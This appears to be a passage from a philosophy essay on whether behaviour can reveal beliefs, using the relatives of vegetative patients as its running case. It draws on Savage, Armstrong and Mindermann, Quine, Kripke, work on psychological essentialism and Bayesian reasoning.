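Different beliefs can lead to the same choices with any bets and any events. An option's value to someone is the sum, over all states of the world, of the probability he gives each state multiplied by the utility of what he would get in it. If we multiply each state's probability by a positive number, which can differ between states, and divide the utilities in that state by the same number, the products stay the same. The new probabilities may no longer add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total corrects this and changes the value of every option by the same factor. A person with the new probabilities and utilities would therefore make exactly the same choices.

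The prize is worth 1 to Mr Smith if his wife survives and 0.25 if she dies. Multiplying his probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 by these values gives 0.5 and 0.125, which add up to 0.625. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the prize is now worth 1 in both states. A pessimist who gave his wife a 10 per cent chance of survival, but valued money thirty-six times as much if she lived, would bet in the same way.

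Observers can fit any probability strictly between zero and one to these bets. According to Baccelli, who credits the algebra to the economist Edi Karni, the only safe conclusion about belief is that a man who cares what a bet pays in some event must think the event has some chance of happening.

Sometimes an observer can at least tell that a person's bets reflect more than his beliefs. Baccelli describes a husband who would become more cautious if his wife died, so that a prize of *x* dollars is worth *x* to him if she lives but only the square root of *x* if she dies. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. For $100, he would rather bet on a one-in-ten event in which she lives (worth 10 to him) than on her death (worth 5). For $9, he would rather bet on her death (worth 1.5) than on the one-in-ten event (worth 0.9). How likely he thinks something is shouldn't depend on the size of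 the prize, so the observer knows that something else is affecting his bets. Another husband would become an ascetic if his wife died and prefer not to have the money. He would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, which would also alert the observer.

A husband may think his wife is as likely to live as to die. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he bets exactly as if he were certain that she will live. If he would enjoy money half as much then, he bets as if he put her chances at two in three. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions, which suggests that an observer can infer the wrong belief even from consistent choices.

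### Savage's reply and a way round the problem

Savage answered that the example misdescribes the prizes, which are outcomes such as "$50 and she has survived" and "$50 and she has died" rather than sums of money. Mr Smith can reasonably value these differently. That is surely right about him, but it makes the method hard to apply, because Savage's theorem needs preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. These now include an option that pays "$50 and she has survived" even if she dies. Baccelli also objects that the redescription rules out every case in which the value of a prize depends on what happens, even though economists who study insurance find such cases ordinary.

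Karni and David Schmeidler found a way to separate Mr Smith's probabilities from his values. They would ask him to rank imaginary lotteries with stated chances, such as a 70 per cent chance of "$100 and she has survived" and a 30 per cent chance of "nothing and she has died". Because the chances are given, his own opinion of the operation does not affect his answers, which show how much he values each outcome. The researcher can then use those values to work out his probabilities from his ordinary bets.

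However, nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between his wife's survival and her death, so he can only tell us which he would prefer. Baccelli argues that every complete solution will rely on preferences that choices cannot reveal, so a person's choices alone are not enough to identify his beliefs about an event he cannot influence. The son cannot influence whether his mother is aware, so the same should hold for his beliefs about her awareness.

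Offering him a bet might not reveal his belief either, because the offer itself could change it. If a doctor offered the son good odds on a bet that his mother was aware, he might wonder what the doctor had seen on the scan. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, in *States and Eventualities*, argue that decision theory implicitly assumes that uncertain events are independent of how we observe someone's preferences, and that this limits how well choices can define or measure belief.

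### What representation theorems leave out

Savage's result is one of several representation theorems. According to these theorems, if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then we can represent that person as having probabilities and utilities and choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg reject the common use of these theorems as an account of what degrees of belief are.

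Representation theorems show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, they can be represented as coming from degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. Lyle Zynda points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break those laws. So a person's degrees of belief may not be probabilities even if their preferences can be represented that way.

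Suppose a man's confidence in anything is the square of the probability that Savage would assign him. He has confidence 0.25 that a fair coin will land heads, 0.25 that it will land tails, and 1 that it will land one way or the other. These don't add up as probabilities must. But when he decides, he weighs each outcome by the square root of his confidence, which is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so he chooses exactly as an ordinary bettor would.

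For an interpretationist, this man is probably just an ordinary bettor described in a different notation, at least if he also talks like one. The two descriptions would be like 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which are the same temperature. If beliefs are inner representations, there could be a real difference between his brain and an ordinary bettor's, although it would hardly matter to anyone at a hospital. Mr Smith's case can't be a matter of notation, because a man who thinks the odds are even and a man who is 80 per cent confident disagree about how likely his wife is to live, and they might give her different advice.

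### People who reason badly

Everyone in the examples so far has weighed probabilities and values correctly, even if their values were unusual, but real people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is. They were writing for machine-learning researchers who want AI systems to learn what people value by watching what they do.

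They divide a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad. They also assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer does.

Even with that knowledge, the observer can't rule out any reward function at all. The proof takes one line: for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three odd explanations that always fit. Applied to the son, they are:

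- he wants nothing, and his planner makes him visit regardless;
- he wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, for no further reason, and he does it;
- he wants to do anything except what he does at each moment, and his planner always picks the action he wants least.

The paper's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out even these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the son's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, and the three odd ones contain very little else. Reversing an explanation, so that he wants the opposite and always does the opposite of what he wants, takes only two minus signs. By this measure, the explanation that he is loving and reasons well is no simpler than one in which he is hateful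 and gets everything backwards.

A realistic explanation of someone's behaviour is probably more complex than an odd one, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

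Two parts of the argument are less secure than the one-line proof. First, a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, so the result holds only for languages that seem reasonable. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. The result also applies only to inferences from behaviour alone. If the son's desires are inner representations, evidence about how his brain produces the visits could in principle rule out a planner that does not depend on what he wants.

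The paper is about desires, but its argument also applies to beliefs, because false beliefs can make someone act against his own interests. If we maintain that the son wants only to comfort a mother who can hear him, we can still explain why he stays home one day by supposing that he thinks she is asleep or that visitors tire her.

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that people can sometimes know what others want. People judge one another's motives all the time, and their judgments often agree. Since observation alone could not produce this agreement, they infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and they argue that any machine that infers human values will need some too.

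### Assuming that people are rational and mostly right

Philosophers had proposed assumptions of this kind decades earlier, arguing that we need them to understand anyone at all. Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should assume that people are largely consistent and that most of their beliefs are true by the interpreter's own standards, because someone who was wrong about nearly everything would have no recognisable beliefs for us to disagree with.

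David Lewis allowed for more error. In his essay *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he held that we should attribute to people the beliefs and desires they ought to have, given their evidence, upbringing and experience, including mistaken beliefs if their evidence was misleading. The beliefs and desires we attribute should also make sense of what they do. Dennett's method is to predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. In his view, if these predictions are reliably correct, it has those beliefs.

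These assumptions rule out the hopelessly irrational son who wants the opposite of everything he does, and the son who wants nothing. They rule out that the man running down the platform wants to miss his train and believes running will make him late. We can also credit the son with thousands of ordinary beliefs, such as that there is a bed in the room, that the woman in it is his mother and that water is wet, because he would have to be in a very strange condition to lack them.

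Assuming that Mr Smith is rational, however, is not enough to identify his belief. The man with even odds, the man with 80 per cent confidence and the pessimist who gives his wife one chance in ten are all rational. For the same reason, assuming that a relative is rational doesn't tell us whether they are sure that the patient is present or 95 per cent sure that she is gone.

Lewis's appeal to evidence does better. If the doctors have told Mr Smith that his wife has an even chance of surviving, and he has no other information, then he ought to believe them, and we should explain his bets by saying that money will mean less to him if she dies. That is the right answer, but it assumes that his belief matches the evidence we have. This charitable assumption helps least when we want to find out whether someone disagrees with us. If Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants to know what he thinks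 because he may know better than the other doctors, we can't make that assumption without begging the question.

People also differ about what rationality requires. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. So two careful interpreters could apply the same principle to the same son and attribute different beliefs to him.

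How serious this problem is depends on what beliefs are. Davidson thought charity is part of what it is to have beliefs, rather than an empirical guess about people. If beliefs are inner representations, charity is only a rule of thumb about how human minds usually work, and the son may be an exception.

### Charity towards a grieving relative

An interpreter who assumes that the son is rational assumes that he believes what his evidence supports and that his hopes don't affect his beliefs. Grief is a reason to doubt this. The assumption is doubtful for S.R., who was hopeful, for Tim, who found his belief comforting, and for Brian, who seemed to contradict himself about whether his brother was dead.

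An interpreter can try to make sense of Brian and S.R. as rational by revising what they are taken to want or mean. Perhaps Brian used "dead" in two senses, and perhaps S.R. was only acting on a small chance that her husband could hear. But people sometimes believe things because they can't bear not to, and we will miss denial when it occurs if we always find a reading on which the relative is being reasonable. To allow for denial, we need to know how much of it there is and in which direction it works, and we can't learn that from his behaviour at the bedside.

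Davidson and Dennett can accept some of this. Davidson thought we can recognise irrationality only against a background of beliefs and actions that make sense. A grieving man who drives to the hospital, parks and finds the right ward provides plenty of that background. Dennett accepted that when someone falls far enough short of rationality, exactly what he believes may be indeterminate, and Brian could be such a case.

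It is also unclear what a relative's evidence supports. Bedside diagnosis misses awareness often enough that a reasonable son could accept his mother's diagnosis or doubt it. Under Lewis's principle, we should credit him with the opinion he ought to have, but he could reasonably hold a wide range of opinions, and his visits fit all of them.

Suppose we somehow knew that the son accepts the diagnosis. Under the principle of charity, we should still attribute true beliefs to him where we can, but his interpreters disagree about whether his mother is a person. A nurse who holds the biological theory thinks the mother is still a person. If the nurse is charitable, she will say that the son knows this and visits because he wants to do right by his mother. A doctor who holds the psychological theory thinks the person is gone. If he is equally charitable, he will say that the son knows this and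 visits out of loyalty to the woman she was. Both explanations make the son rational and correct by the interpreter's standards, and both fit every visit he has made in three years.

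## Why the concept behind a belief can stay open when the motives are known

The nurse and the doctor could settle part of their disagreement by finding out what the son wants. Suppose they learn that he never made his father a promise, doesn't find the visits soothing, and isn't hedging, because he accepts that his mother will never be aware of anything again. He comes because he thinks every person deserves company and clean hair, and he counts her as a person. Then the doctor was wrong about him, but the nurse still can't say what he thinks makes his mother a person, or whether he has any view about that.

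### Five cases and four theories

Over his life the son has dealt with healthy adults, people who were asleep, newborn babies and his mother, and he saw his father's body before the funeral. The table shows whether the individual in front of him is a person under each theory of personhood.

| Case | Psychological | Biological | Relational | Soul-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
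| Sleeper | Yes, if unused abilities count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn baby | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vegetative patient who will never regain awareness | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes, unless the soul has already left |
| Corpse | No | No | Disputed | No |

A sleeping woman isn't thinking abstractly or pursuing goals, so a defender of the psychological theory has to count abilities she has but isn't using. This is easy to accept for someone who will use them again when she wakes, but harder for someone in a coma who may never wake. The theory's defenders disagree about newborn babies, because a baby can feel pain but has no abstract thoughts. Relational theorists disagree about the last two rows, the vegetative patient and the corpse. Lindemann excludes both, while Stokes would count even the dead as persons.

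The son treated everyone on this list as a person except his father's body. His conduct is evidence against the psychological theory, but it fits the biological and soul-based theories in every case. It also fits the relational theory if its defender holds that personhood ends at death. The biological and soul-based theories differ about whether his father still exists somewhere, but they agree that he isn't in the coffin.

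He may also hold none of them. He could have learned who counts as a person one case at a time, without any general idea that covers the cases, much as a child learns which dogs on the street bite.

### Quine's rabbit

Philosophers of language have argued about a very similar problem since W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part", or "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's history. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so the speaker would say yes to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever it meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that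 one, but he would first have to translate "same", and the local word might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as".

The speaker in this story is honest and eager to help, so his motives aren't the source of the difficulty. According to Dolan (1967), Quine concluded that different translation manuals can each fit everything that speakers of both languages are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into sentences that aren't even roughly equivalent.

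Martin and Smith (1974) separate two claims in Quine's argument. The first, about evidence, is that a translator has to guess, as any scientist does in going from observations to a theory. The second, about what there is to discover, is that a translation is correct only relative to some manual. Someone can accept the first claim and still think that "gavagai" definitely means "rabbit". In the same way, we could admit that the son's conduct underdetermines his theory of personhood without admitting that the theory is indeterminate.

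Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that Quine had overlooked how words combine. A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white undetached part, so if "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", speakers should agree that there is a white gavagai. If they don't, the translation looks wrong. Quine's defenders can keep it by translating the local word for "white" as "part of a white animal", but each such adjustment makes the translation manual clumsier.

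The word "person" allows the same kind of reinterpretation. Saying that every person was once a baby suggests that the speaker counts babies as persons, but someone who thinks babies become persons later can say it too, just as we can say that every prime minister was once a baby although no baby was ever prime minister.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises the problem for a single speaker using her own language. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called quus, where *x* quus *y* is the sum of *x* and *y* if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. She has worked out that 20 + 30 is 50 and 56 + 56 is 112, and quus gives the same results. For 68 and 57, however, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

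She will say she never meant anything so silly by the plus sign. Kripke's imaginary sceptic asks what fact about her makes this true. Her past sums fit both operations. If she says she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

Many philosophers answer that she meant addition because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so she has no disposition to give their sum. He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. A man who regularly forgets to carry will give wrong sums, but if his dispositions fixed what he meant by "plus", those sums would be correct for some other operation.

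A rule like quus is easy to construct for the son, who has visited for three years. Everything he has done fits the rule that a living human being is a person, and it also fits the rule that a living human being is a person until she has been unaware for ten years.

Kripke's objection about mistakes matters more here than it does in arithmetic. Suppose the son would stop thinking of his mother as a person in the eleventh year. His concept may have had that limit all along, or he may by then be worn out and no longer applying it properly. We can tell that the man who forgets to carry has made a mistake because we know how to add, but we have no agreed answer about the mother to check the son against.

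The son's case is also harder because many people hold each of the theories that fit his conduct, whereas we can ignore quus on the grounds that nobody has ever meant it.

### Behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour guided by one

A rule can describe someone's behaviour perfectly without influencing it. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two English grammars that generate exactly the same sentences, one in the old Latin style and the other by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys and of native speakers, but each guides only the boys who learned from it.

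Quine says that a rule fits behaviour when it truly describes that behaviour, but guides it only when the person knows the rule and can state it. Falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist whose movements round a corner fit complicated equations that she need not know.

Suppose three sons have mothers in the same condition. One learned as a boy that a person is someone with a soul. Another teaches biology and has decided that a person is a living human organism. The third has never thought about it. All three wash their mothers and talk to them, so both theories fit the behaviour of all three. Each theory guides the son who holds it, but by Quine's definition neither guides the third.

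The claim that the third son has a tacit theory falls in between. It means that a theory guides him although he can't state it. Quine was criticising a claim of this kind by Noam Chomsky and his followers, who held that native speakers unconsciously follow one grammar and not another that generates the same sentences. Quine didn't call this impossible, but he asked for evidence. The evidence would have to be some disposition other than accepting the right sentences, since the two grammars agree about those. He suggested that speakers might be disposed to make certain inferences and not others.

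Asking people may not provide that evidence. One grammar might divide a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Quine complains that if we ask native speakers which division is real, we are asking a question we don't understand ourselves. The son can at least answer "Is she a person because she is alive?", since it is ordinary English. But he may come up with a theory on the spot that played no part in his earlier visits.

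Quine describes an experiment in Geneva in which Leo Apostel and colleagues tested whether people recognise analytic sentences, which are true purely because of what their words mean, without asking them directly. They gave people several untitled lists of sentences, one containing only analytic sentences, and asked them to add new sentences to the lists where they belonged. Anyone with an unspoken grasp of the category should have managed this without knowing its name. Quine reports that the results were at best indecisive.

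### What would make a tacit theory real

Evans and Martin Davies proposed a way to tell whether someone tacitly knows a theory or merely behaves in a way that fits it. Evans's example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. Every sentence with the name "a" is about John, and every sentence with the predicate "F" is about being bald. One theory of this language has a hundred rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has a rule for each of the twenty words and a way of combining them. The two theories assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences, so the behaviour of anyone who understands the language fits both.

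However, speakers could learn and forget the language in different ways. If a woman forgets whom "a" names and stops understanding all ten sentences about John, but still understands the other ninety, then a single state probably lay behind her understanding of all ten. If she had learned a hundred separate rules, she could lose one sentence and keep the rest. Davies added evidence from revision. If she discovers that "a" names someone else, we can see whether she reinterprets all ten sentences together. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, on Evans's view, the right theory has to match the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that underlie a speaker's dispositions.

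This approach could distinguish a son with a tacit theory from a son with a list of separate verdicts. Suppose a friend persuades him that being alive isn't enough to make someone a person. If his verdicts on his mother and on newborn babies both rest on one idea about living human beings, he should become less sure of both. If the verdicts are independent, he could change his mind about his mother but not about babies.

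It would be harder to find out what that one idea is. In Evans's language, anyone can see that the ten sentences share the name "a". But a baby and an unconscious mother share many features. Both are living organisms, belong to families, and have warm skin and human faces. If the son's verdicts about them change together, the common cause might be a tacit biological theory, or it might be the way most of us respond to a face.

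A response of that kind would probably not be a belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) uses "subdoxastic" for the many psychological states that help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men looked at two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of which Hess had retouched to enlarge her pupils. They regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Something in them had registered the size of her pupils, but we wouldn't say they believed her pupils were larger.

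In Stich's view, beliefs have two features that subdoxastic states lack. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it, and a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose you believe that a rule belongs to English grammar, and that Chomsky is seriously mistaken if it does. You will probably conclude that he is mistaken. But Stich argues that you won't draw that conclusion if the rule is only stored in the part of your mind that processes speech.

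We could apply Stich's standard to the son too. Suppose someone tells him that if every living human organism is a person, then so is every frozen embryo in a fertility clinic. If he believes the general claim, he should either accept this about embryos or start to doubt the claim. If he merely has a state that makes him see his mother as a person, the remark will seem to him to have nothing to do with her. By that standard, he then has no belief about what makes someone a person, however reliably the state picks out the people around him. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) surveys arguments that lead to a similar conclusion about language, that tacit knowledge of the basic rules of meaning is not a genuine attitude of the same kind as belief.

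Stich's two features don't always occur together. An online essay with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who would consciously judge that a grammatical rule holds but never infers anything about Chomsky from it. Similarly, a daughter might agree at once that anyone human and alive is a person, but draw conclusions from it only about her father. It isn't obvious whether she believes the general claim or has only learned to say it.

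### Do people believe in hidden essences?

Psychologists have long disputed whether to credit people with a theory of essences, and they have far better data than anyone has about relatives at a bedside. *Psychological Essentialism and the Structure of Concepts* (2022) defines psychological essentialism as the hypothesis that people represent some categories as having an underlying essence that unites their members and causes their typical features.

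Much of the evidence comes from children. Frank Keil told them about a raccoon that someone had made to look and smell like a skunk. Younger children tended to call it a skunk, but older ones said it was still a raccoon. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman described a baby cow that grew up among pigs, and children typically expected it to moo and have a straight tail. In a study by Gelman and Ellen Markman, most children judged that a squirrel that looked like a rabbit would eat bugs rather than grass, as other squirrels did.

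On the essentialist explanation, a child expects a calf to moo because she thinks that it is a cow, that cows have a hidden essence, and that this essence will make it moo. Michael Strevens, in *The Essentialist Aspect of Naive Theories* (2000), argued that the explanation doesn't need the belief about essences. The child only needs to believe in a causal law, that something about being a cow makes cows moo. She doesn't have to think that this something is an essence, or have any opinion about what it is. Strevens called this the minimal hypothesis.

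Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (2001), in *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts*, replied that by the age of seven, children expect a child to look like his birth parents rather than his adoptive ones. Strevens had suggested that children in the calf study only needed to hear that the animal was a cow. But four-year-olds told that a seed from an apple had been planted among flowers typically predicted an apple tree, although nobody had called it an apple seed. That reply is not decisive, because a child who knows where the seed came from can easily work out what kind of seed it is.

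Their evidence about the structure of categories is stronger, because it includes two results that the minimal hypothesis does not predict. An essence is a single cause behind all of a category's typical features, whereas Strevens's laws allow one cause for a tiger's stripes and an unrelated one for its ferocity. Lee Brooks and Timothy Wood taught people categories that had no defining feature, and afterwards nearly all the learners insisted that there must have been one. In a study by Ahn and others, people read about a category in which one feature caused a second, which caused a third. They judged each feature more central than the one it caused.

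Ahn and colleagues also object that Strevens never explains which regularities count as laws. Hunters killed the dodos, but nobody thinks that getting killed by hunters is part of being a dodo. They argue that children can exclude such cases only if they already have some idea of what kind of cause makes an animal what it is.

The disagreement is partly about how much someone has to believe in order to believe in an essence. Strevens means a commitment to a particular hidden property. For Ahn and colleagues, it is enough that someone thinks something about an animal's biology determines what it is, even if they don't think it has a particular location or defines the category. Keil's other results suggest that it would be wrong to attribute a more demanding belief to many children. When he described an animal that looked like a horse but had the insides and ancestry of a cow, children were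 slower to call it a cow than to call the disguised raccoon a raccoon. A child who firmly believed that the essence was inside the animal should have found the cow just as easy.

*In Defense of Psychological Essentialism* (Xu and Rhemtulla, 2005) defends essences with evidence about manufactured objects, taking an object's essence to be the purpose its maker had in mind. In one study, people judged that an object made to hold tea but used to water flowers was a teapot. By age four, children say that a tool is for what its designer intended, even when someone else uses it differently.

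However, Xu and Rhemtulla also cite one of Keil's results as support for essentialism, though Keil had interpreted it the other way. He told people about a coffee pot that someone had altered to make a bird feeder, and most said that it was now a bird feeder. Keil took this to show that manufactured objects have no essence. Xu and Rhemtulla reply that the alteration gave the object a new intended purpose, and therefore a new essence. If an essentialist could have explained the answer "coffee pot" as well, the answer "bird feeder" gives little support to essentialism. Xu and Rhemtulla end by asking psychologists for more direct tests of whether people believe that essences cause the features they see.

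A minimal hypothesis also works for the son. He may believe that something about being a person means you should have company, and that his mother still has it, without any opinion about what it is. The biological theorist adds that it is being a living human organism, and the soul-based theorist adds that it is a soul. We can explain a single visit without either addition. To defend one of them, we would need some sign that the son has ideas about the step in the middle, as Ahn and colleagues looked for in children.

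### Dead and not dead

There may be no fact about which theory the son holds. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a dispositional account of belief, argues that people are often in between believing something and not believing it. In one of his examples, Ben has learned that a bridge on his way to work is closed and would say so if asked, but he still absent-mindedly drives towards it. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't right to say simply that Ben believes the bridge is closed, or that he doesn't. He compares beliefs with character traits. Once we have said that a man is relaxed among friends and tense among strangers, it makes little sense to ask whether he is really a relaxed man.

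Other philosophers think such questions do have an answer. Marley-Payne argues in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that conflicts between speech and action show that only one of them can be essential to belief. Intellectualists, whose view Marley-Payne rejects, choose speech and conscious judgment, so they would say that Ben believes the bridge is closed.

Brian's statements about whether his brother Aaron was dead seemed to contradict one another, so choosing between speech and action doesn't help determine what he believed. If he used "dead" in two senses, he had two definite and compatible beliefs. Or he might have changed his mind as he talked.

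Or he might be in between, with some of the dispositions of a man whose brother has died, such as grieving for him and talking about him in the past tense, and some of a man whose brother is alive, such as dreading a phone call from the care home. That seems a plausible description of many relatives of vegetative patients, and it would explain why so many of the people Holland and colleagues interviewed struggled to say whether the patient was alive or dead.

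This differs from the indeterminacy Quine had in mind, in which two conflicting translation manuals both work perfectly well. If Brian is in between, it works badly to say either that he believes Aaron is dead or that he doesn't. We would predict him better by listing what he tends to say, do and feel.

The son could fully believe that his mother is a person and still be somewhere between believing and not believing a theory of what makes her one. He might agree that anyone human and alive is a person, and even say so in an argument with her doctor, but feel no inclination to apply this to a stranger who has been unaware since birth. He would then have some of the dispositions that go with the biological theory and lack others. Watching him for longer would show us more exactly which ones he has, but it wouldn't give us a yes or no about whether he holds the theory.

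### Whether some meanings are more natural

David Lewis thought puzzles like quus usually had a right answer. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, because things that share them really are alike. Green is more natural than grue, an invented property that on one version belongs to things examined before a certain date and found green, and to other things if they are blue. Grue things needn't have a colour in common. Lewis held that when two interpretations fit someone's behaviour equally well, the one with the more natural content is correct. On this view, the woman who adds means plus, even if nothing in her past sums or her mind rules out quus.

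Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, discusses the view that the best theory of a language determines what its words mean. Lewis's proposal helps specify what makes a theory the best one, so on this view it is more than a rule of thumb for interpreters. Critics reply that it is mysterious why a speaker's meaning should depend on naturalness if she has never thought about it.

Naturalness excludes the rule with the ten-year limit, since nothing about a patient changes on the tenth anniversary of her injury. It helps much less in choosing among the four theories. Being a living human organism looks like a natural property, and biologists study it. But most people would count an intelligent alien as a person, and being able to think and feel seems at least as natural as belonging to one species. Lewis himself defended a psychological account of what persons are. Having a soul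 may be the most natural candidate of all, but only if souls exist; otherwise there is no such property for the word to refer to. A status that people give one another looks less natural than any of these, but so does being money, and we can still refer to money. An interpreter would already need a view about what persons are to decide which candidate is the most natural, so appealing to naturalness would not settle the question for the nurse and the doctor.

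Even if they could agree, they would learn only what the son's word "person" picks out. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew chemistry. If Lewis is right, their word already picked out H₂O, because that was the natural kind in their rivers and wells, but none of them held the theory that water is H₂O. Similarly, the son's word might pick out living human organisms although he has never thought of a person as an organism. The man who learned about souls as a boy might use the word for the same individuals, and he would then have a false theory about each of them.

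## How far conduct shifts the odds between rival beliefs

The son's visits fit several explanations, but they can still be evidence for one over another if they are more likely under it. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the visits shift the odds between the two.

### Bayes' rule and a week of visits

For two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and an observation E, the rule is

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂).

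P(E | H₁) is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true. The left-hand side gives the odds between the hypotheses after the observation, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if both hypotheses make the observation very probable.

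The son's behaviour is strong evidence that he thinks his mother is still there only if we wouldn't expect the same behaviour from a man who thinks she has gone. It's easy to overlook this half of the ratio when he behaves just as we would expect of a man who thinks she is still there.

The table compares three of the rival attributions using illustrative probabilities, since nobody has measured the real ones. The observer starts by considering the three equally likely. He first learns that the son visited in a particular week, and then that the son discussed his mother's funeral with his sister across the bed.

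| What the son thinks | Before | Chance of a visit | After the visit | Chance of the funeral talk | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is still present | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| She is gone but he owes her care | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| No settled view | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.31 |

We calculate the fourth column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a visit, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. The visit has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, between the first two rows, so it barely changes the odds. The conversation has a ratio of 0.1/0.6, and the odds after it are more than five to one that he thinks she is gone rather than present.

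With the same figures, a missed week would be more informative than a visit. Its probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2 in the first two rows, so it would halve the odds that he thinks she is present. Behaviour that nearly everyone expects, such as a visit, carries little information. But the figures assume that people are more likely to stay away when they think the patient has gone. M.B.'s case is a reason to be careful about that assumption, because M.B. struggled to visit despite not accepting that the patient had gone.

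The 0.1 in the first row is an average over two beliefs. A son who thinks his mother is present may think that she can hear him or that she is unaware, and only the first belief gives him a strong reason not to discuss her funeral in front of her. Suppose the first belief makes up three-quarters of the row and gives the conversation a 2 per cent chance, while the second makes up the rest and gives it a 34 per cent chance, which together average 0.1. After both observations, the probability that he thinks she can hear him falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, while the probability that he thinks she is present but unaware rises slightly, from 0.083 to 0.093. The conversation is therefore strong evidence against "still present" as a whole, but slight evidence for the one version that conflicts with the psychological theory of personhood.

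### Ten visits are not ten pieces of evidence

The son's three years of weekly visits do not justify the confidence we would get by multiplying a weak likelihood ratio once for each visit. With a ratio of 0.9/0.8, ten visits give about 3.2, which is useful evidence, but all 156 give odds of about 95 million to one that he thinks she is present and not gone.

The visits are not independent, so we may multiply their likelihood ratios only if each ratio uses the probability of that visit given both the hypothesis and the earlier visits. Once he has come for nine weeks running, he will very probably come in the tenth whatever he believes, because he has a routine and the nurses expect him. The ratio for the tenth visit is therefore close to 1.

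In an extreme case, every son either visits every week or never visits. Suppose that 90 per cent of sons who think their mother is present visit every week, as do 80 per cent of sons who think she is gone. Then the probability of ten visits in ten weeks is 0.9 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, the same as for one visit in one week or 156 in 156. Some real sons start visiting and then give up, so ten visits tell us a bit more than one, but nowhere near ten times as much.

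The same applies to different acts with one cause. Washing her, brushing her hair and telling her about the grandchildren may all follow from a single decision to look after her properly. Treating them as three separate signs that he thinks she is there would count that decision three times.

### A theory starts behind the belief it entails

Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the son believes his mother is a person. The biological theory, together with the obvious fact that she is alive, entails that she is a person. If the son can draw that conclusion, he can't hold the theory without also believing that she is a person, so the probability that he holds the theory is at most one half.

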